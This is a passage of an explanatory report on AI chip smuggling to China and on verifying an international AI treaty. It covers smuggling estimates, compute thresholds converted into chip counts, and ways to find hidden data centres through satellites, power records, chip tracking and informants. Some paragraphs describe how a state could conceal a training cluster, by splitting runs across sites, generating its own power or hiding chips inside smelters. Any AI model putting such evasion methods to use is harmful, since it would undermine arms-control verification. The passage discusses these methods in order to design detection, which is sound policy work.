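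### Estimates of smuggling to China

Court cases cover only the smuggling that somebody discovered, so researchers have tried to estimate the rest. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Among listings that gave the seller's stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 accelerators and card listings about 400. This implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS called the data patchy and likely unreliable. It also used a model built from press reports, and estimated that smugglers had moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024.

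Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the scale of the trade in two ways. The first was to add up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The researchers lowered this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undiscovered cases. The second was to estimate sales inside China by multiplying the number of vendors by the chips each one sold. For 2024, they assumed roughly 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year.

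The first method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, the second about 700,000, and the combination 660,000. These are the estimates as Epoch compares them, including one by an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology:

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% interval in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
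| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

The three estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch's model of sales inside China closely follows the one from CNAS. Epoch also averaged the results of its two methods, which it acknowledges narrows the range. That is reasonable only if the two methods have different errors, but both rely on some of the same press reports.

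Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of smuggling gets discovered. Epoch assumed about 25%, with a range of 10–80%. If discovered schemes brought 150,000 H100-equivalents to China, the total smuggled would be 600,000 at a 25% share, 1.5 million at 10%, and just under 190,000 at 80%. At the top of Epoch's range for total smuggling, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI computing power.

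Two of the known cases, Super Micro and a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed, account for about 250,000 of the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's list. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia accelerators by November 2025, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. In a nuclear account, the difference of about 50,000 chips would be a huge amount of material unaccounted for (MUF).

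The 50,000 chips were not necessarily smuggled. Some could have been in storage or at sites Nvidia did not visit, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none reached China. As of Business Today's report, American authorities had opened a criminal investigation into Megaspeed but had not announced any charges.

Trade statistics can also point to smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. This gap resembles a shipper/receiver difference, and Epoch considers it consistent with smuggling, though customs offices can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as classifying the same goods differently. If smuggling is the cause, the Chinese figures may be more accurate because selling these chips isn't illegal in China. Under a treaty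 that limited China's own chips, Chinese officials would have a reason to hide the imports too.

### What Nvidia has said

In May 2025, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told reporters that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, according to Bloomberg. That same month, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, as Business Today later reported.

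By December 2026, Nvidia's position was narrower. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help in chip smuggling* reports that Huang told lawmakers Nvidia had obeyed the export laws and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. Prosecutors had subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, and the company said it was cooperating.

Huang's later statement could be true even if Epoch's highest estimate is right, because it concerns what Nvidia believed about its customers when it sold the chips. A front company can deceive a manufacturer, and a buyer can decide to resell chips it bought in good faith. Nvidia's decision in November 2026 to require location software from foreign cloud companies suggests that it now sees a need to check on chips after selling them.

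## How many undeclared chips matter, and whether they could be found

The IAEA treats 8 kg of missing plutonium as a significant quantity, but no international body has set an equivalent figure for AI chips. Without one, inspectors who find 500 chips missing from a registry can't judge whether the gap is trivial or large enough for a serious violation.

### From a training limit to a number of chips

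Most proposals for an AI agreement start by limiting how much computation a developer may use to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four set a ceiling. One would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, one above 10²⁵, and two above 10²⁷. The European Union already imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, as Ansari notes, but doesn't ban such models.

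To convert a ceiling into a number of chips, one also needs a speed and a deadline:

chips = operations ÷ (top speed of one chip × utilisation × seconds available)

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice, since chips spend some of their time waiting for data. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. They also assume 8-bit arithmetic, for which an H100's top speed is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. One H100 then completes about 8.6 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so a run of 10²⁴ operations needs 117 H100s to finish in that time, or 234 at 25% utilisation.

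| H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 117 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 117 days |

How many chips make up a significant quantity therefore depends on how long a violator can keep them running. If inspectors could find any hidden site within 12 days, a violator would need about 1,000 H100s to reach 10²⁴ operations before they arrived. If a site could stay hidden for two years, 16 would be enough.

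This is partly why the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets groups of up to 16 H100s stay outside monitored facilities. They considered two years somewhat impractical for a violator. They also wanted to spare hobbyists, who rarely own that many chips, and thought smaller groups would be even harder to find. They accept that the limit might have to fall to eight.

Sixteen chips are a bigger problem if the violator starts from an existing model. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone could download many of them. The draft therefore sets a lower ceiling of 10²³ operations for post-training, the further training of a finished model. Sixteen H100s would reach that ceiling in 73 days.

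*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers a much larger scale. It examines ways to oversee the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, and does not cover smaller activities. At the speed assumed above, 2,000 H100s running for 90 days would complete about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 15 times the draft treaty's ceiling. The scales differ mostly because Baker and colleagues want to check compliance with rules on the most advanced models, while Scher and colleagues want to stop progress towards superintelligence altogether.

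### Why the number keeps falling

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if 117 H100s can train a model in 100 days, training an equally capable one in the same time would take 39 after one year, 13 after two and four or five after three. A treaty body could lower its ceiling to keep up, but inspectors would then have to find ever smaller groups of chips.

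The improvement can also be sudden. The same research attributes a 7.2-fold saving to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which is equal to nearly two years of average progress. Another such advance could make a safe limit unsafe with little warning. The draft treaty therefore restricts research on AI algorithms as well as chips. Limits on algorithm research are probably harder to enforce because algorithms, unlike chips, have no serial numbers to track.

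A violator can also divide a training run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s in 20 data centres of 5,000 each. They argue that a state determined to cheat could afford this even if it cost 30% more than using one site. Google trained its Gemini models across several data centres, though it had its own fast network between them. Researchers are working on methods in which the sites exchange results less often.

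The limit would therefore have to apply to a country's total stock of undeclared chips as well as to each building. A state that split 8 kg of plutonium among 20 hiding places would have to bring it together to make a bomb, but chips in 20 places can work on the same model without being moved.

### What happens to a hidden stock as it ages

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a state that hides enough for a bomb today will still have enough after several centuries. But a hidden stock of chips matters less over time, because the rest of the world keeps buying newer ones.

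If a state had hidden 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, they would have made up 0.5% of the world's stock of about 20.2 million. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025. Three more years at that pace would multiply it by 27, to about 545 million, and reduce the hidden share to 0.02%. Growth may well slow, but even if the stock only doubled each year, the share would fall to 0.06%.

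That would be reassuring if the main fear were that a secret project might overtake the declared ones. Developers with far more computing power would probably stay ahead, since they could use the same improvements in algorithms. But if the fear is that someone will build a model that is dangerous in itself, Scher and colleagues argue that only the absolute number of unmonitored chips matters. If algorithms improve threefold each year, then after three years the 100,000 hidden chips could train a model that would have required 2.7 million of them at the start, even though their share of the world's computing power would have fallen by a factor of 27.

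The draft treaty would allow limits on the yearly production of AI chips, which could also slow the fall in the hidden chips' share of computing power. It would bar declared chips from large training runs, so a hidden stock with only 0.02% of the world's computing power could still be the only hardware available for prohibited training.

Hidden chips wear out, and if inspectors monitored all new production, the owner would struggle to replace them. The number of working hidden chips would then fall in absolute terms too, but estimating how quickly would require better figures on permanent failures. The owner could slow the wear by keeping some chips switched off.

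### What an observer can see from outside

*How to Catch a GPU*, a July 2026 paper by Koopmanschap and Barten, is the most direct attempt to work out how small a hidden site can be before outsiders can no longer find it. They divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping violations at monitored sites, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. They ask whether each task remains possible as the number of chips needed for a violation falls.

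At monitored sites, they argue, inspectors can shut off the power as a last resort. For new chips, governments can halt production at the few factories that make them. Neither measure depends much on whether a violation takes 100,000 chips or 100. Finding hidden sites does, because a small data centre looks like many other buildings. The most recognisable feature is its cooling equipment:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
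|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary packaged air-conditioning | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building would stand out in a satellite image. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container and has no unusual equipment outside.

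Electricity records become less useful in the same way. By one estimate, 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 MW. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of power day and night. The records could help inspectors choose which sites to visit, but the utility would have to hand them over.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still detect most sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are much less likely to detect smaller ones. They acknowledge that this number rests on a single piece of open research, Joshua Clymer's program for finding data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all those below, of which there were only four (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The sample therefore seems to have contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so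 the real limit could be anywhere in that range.

The paper also doesn't report how often the program wrongly flagged other buildings as data centres. If it scanned a million buildings and made this mistake with 1% of them, inspectors would have 10,000 false leads to check. Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from electricity use either.

The estimate will also become outdated as chips improve, because satellites detect signs of heat and power, not computing capacity. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, chips three years newer than the H100 would provide 10,000 H100-equivalents with about 2.4 MW, less than the largest site that Clymer's program missed.

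All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think active concealment makes it impossible to rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect the largest to be difficult to conceal. A state could generate its own electricity, disconnect the site from the internet, or put the chips in a building that already has heavy power and cooling equipment. Because of this last possibility, Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to aluminium smelters. Vibration sensors could help with underground sites, but someone has to place them nearby, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching.

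Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than the published research suggests. Scher and colleagues think agencies could probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100.

The strictest training limit is therefore the hardest to enforce by looking for buildings. A violator would need about 100,000 H100s for four months, or 10,000 for more than three years, to reach 10²⁷ operations, and outsiders would have some chance of noticing either. Reaching 10²⁴ would take only 1,000 H100s for 12 days.

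Scher and colleagues allow for this in their timetable for finding existing chips. Authorities would locate clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. These deadlines closely match the time each size of cluster needs to reach 10²⁴ operations. The IAEA similarly sets shorter detection goals for material that a state could turn into a weapon more quickly. But authorities would have only ten days to find clusters of 1,000, the size at which Scher and colleagues are unsure that anyone can find them from outside. Authorities would have to rely on sales records, interviews and visits.

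### Tracking chips or searching for data centres

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips partly because a small site needs little power. A hidden site of 5,000 H100s would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and many existing data centres have that much power. They add that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each able to produce tens of megawatts of electricity or more. Power demand alone would therefore be a poor way to find a set of small sites working together.

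They also point out that most data centres contain no AI chips. A rule that opened every medium-sized data centre to foreign inspectors would cover those that run classified government networks, and states would resist it. Once inside, inspectors would still have to look for AI chips. Fewer than 20 factories make the chips, however, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory.

The argument is strongest for chips that factories haven't made yet. For chips already made, inspectors would depend on old sales records, which may be false for smuggled chips. A search for buildings could find chips that a front company bought or that came from a secret factory, because it doesn't rely on anyone's list. Scher and Thiergart recommend both tracking chips and searching for buildings, with more effort on the chips.

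Each method also makes the other more useful. If sales records show that 80,000 chips are missing in one country, intelligence agencies know they may be looking for one site of about 80 MW or several smaller ones. If only 500 are missing, a satellite search is probably a waste of time, and investigators would do better to question the last known buyer. An unexplained row of cooling towers, in turn, gives inspectors a reason to ask who owns the chips at the site.

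### The traces that hidden chips leave

Environmental sampling has shown that nuclear work can contaminate a building with particles that remain long after it stops. A data centre gives off heat only while it is running. If the owner switches off the chips and moves them, inspectors may find an empty hall with a large power supply, but no physical evidence of which chips were there or what they did. Chips stored in a warehouse for later use give off neither heat nor radiation.

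Even a working cluster can be inconspicuous. Ansari cites BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, whose training used about 3,600 kWh a day. This is an average of 150 kW, only slightly more than the container-sized site in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. The heavy data traffic between the chips stays inside the building, so someone monitoring the internet connection wouldn't see it.

Purchase records and what people know are more lasting evidence, because somebody has to buy the chips, install the cooling, repair the servers and write the training software. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research, few enough for a government to notice if a group of them stopped publishing and moved to the same town.

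### Informants

Baker and colleagues describe six approaches to verification. Three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. The other three use security features in the chips or monitoring devices attached to them. Inspectors can't attach devices to chips at a site they don't know about, so they would depend heavily on people to find hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

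If 200 people know about a secret site and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. It is also 18% with 200 people if each has a 0.1% chance, which could easily happen if the state chose loyal staff and threatened their families. Small sites are easier to keep secret because fewer people know about them and they are also harder to see.

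The calculation assumes that people decide independently whether to report, and that someone takes their reports seriously. A large workforce doesn't guarantee a useful informant, especially in a dictatorship. Iraq kept its nuclear weapons programme secret until 1991, even though about 27,000 people worked on it.

In May 2026, the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people to report illegal chip exports. Under the terms described in Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, an informant whose original information led to a successful case would receive 10–30% of the fines collected. BIS, the US export-control agency, would have to set up a secure reporting website within 120 days and open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Employers could not dismiss or harass staff who lawfully reported a violation.

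The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act still needed a vote in the House of Representatives. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) named three other chip bills in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. The Act wasn't among them, so it may still have been waiting for that vote.

If it became law, the act would probably be most useful against smuggling through companies, where an accountant or warehouse worker could expose a scheme and the company could pay a fine. It would offer much less to an engineer at a secret government site, because a foreign state is unlikely to pay an American fine and the engineer would need protection from that state rather than from an employer. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues calls for protected reporting channels. They also suggest that national leaders present reporting as a patriotic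 duty, but a government that was itself hiding chips would have strong reasons not to do so.

### How much doubt a government will accept

Even with satellites, sales records and informants, inspectors could never show that a country had no undeclared chips. Governments would have to decide how many undetected chips they could tolerate. They faced a similar choice when they tried to ban nuclear tests.

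In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear explosions. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, while Washington asked for seven. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The judgements were political because every visit gave some assurance but also an opportunity for spying.

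The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

Technical evidence mattered in that dispute but couldn't settle it. Daley gives the example of setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity, which weakens the seismic signal. How well this would hide a test depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban treated any remaining chance of cheating as unacceptable, while supporters stressed how difficult the method was and what a state stood to lose if caught.

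An agreement on AI chips would raise the same kind of argument. Governments would have to settle how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, with what probability, and how soon. More access for inspectors would reduce doubt, but a detailed chip inventory would also show a rival how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power. Daley expects a cycle in which states restrict access for fear of spying, and the remaining doubt leads their rivals to demand more access. He recommends that the two sides test detection methods together before their positions harden.

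Negotiators could follow the example of the 1963 treaty and leave out whatever they can't verify. On the published evidence, that might mean ignoring clusters of fewer than 10,000 H100s. Inspection would be manageable, but a cluster just under the limit could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in a little more than a day.
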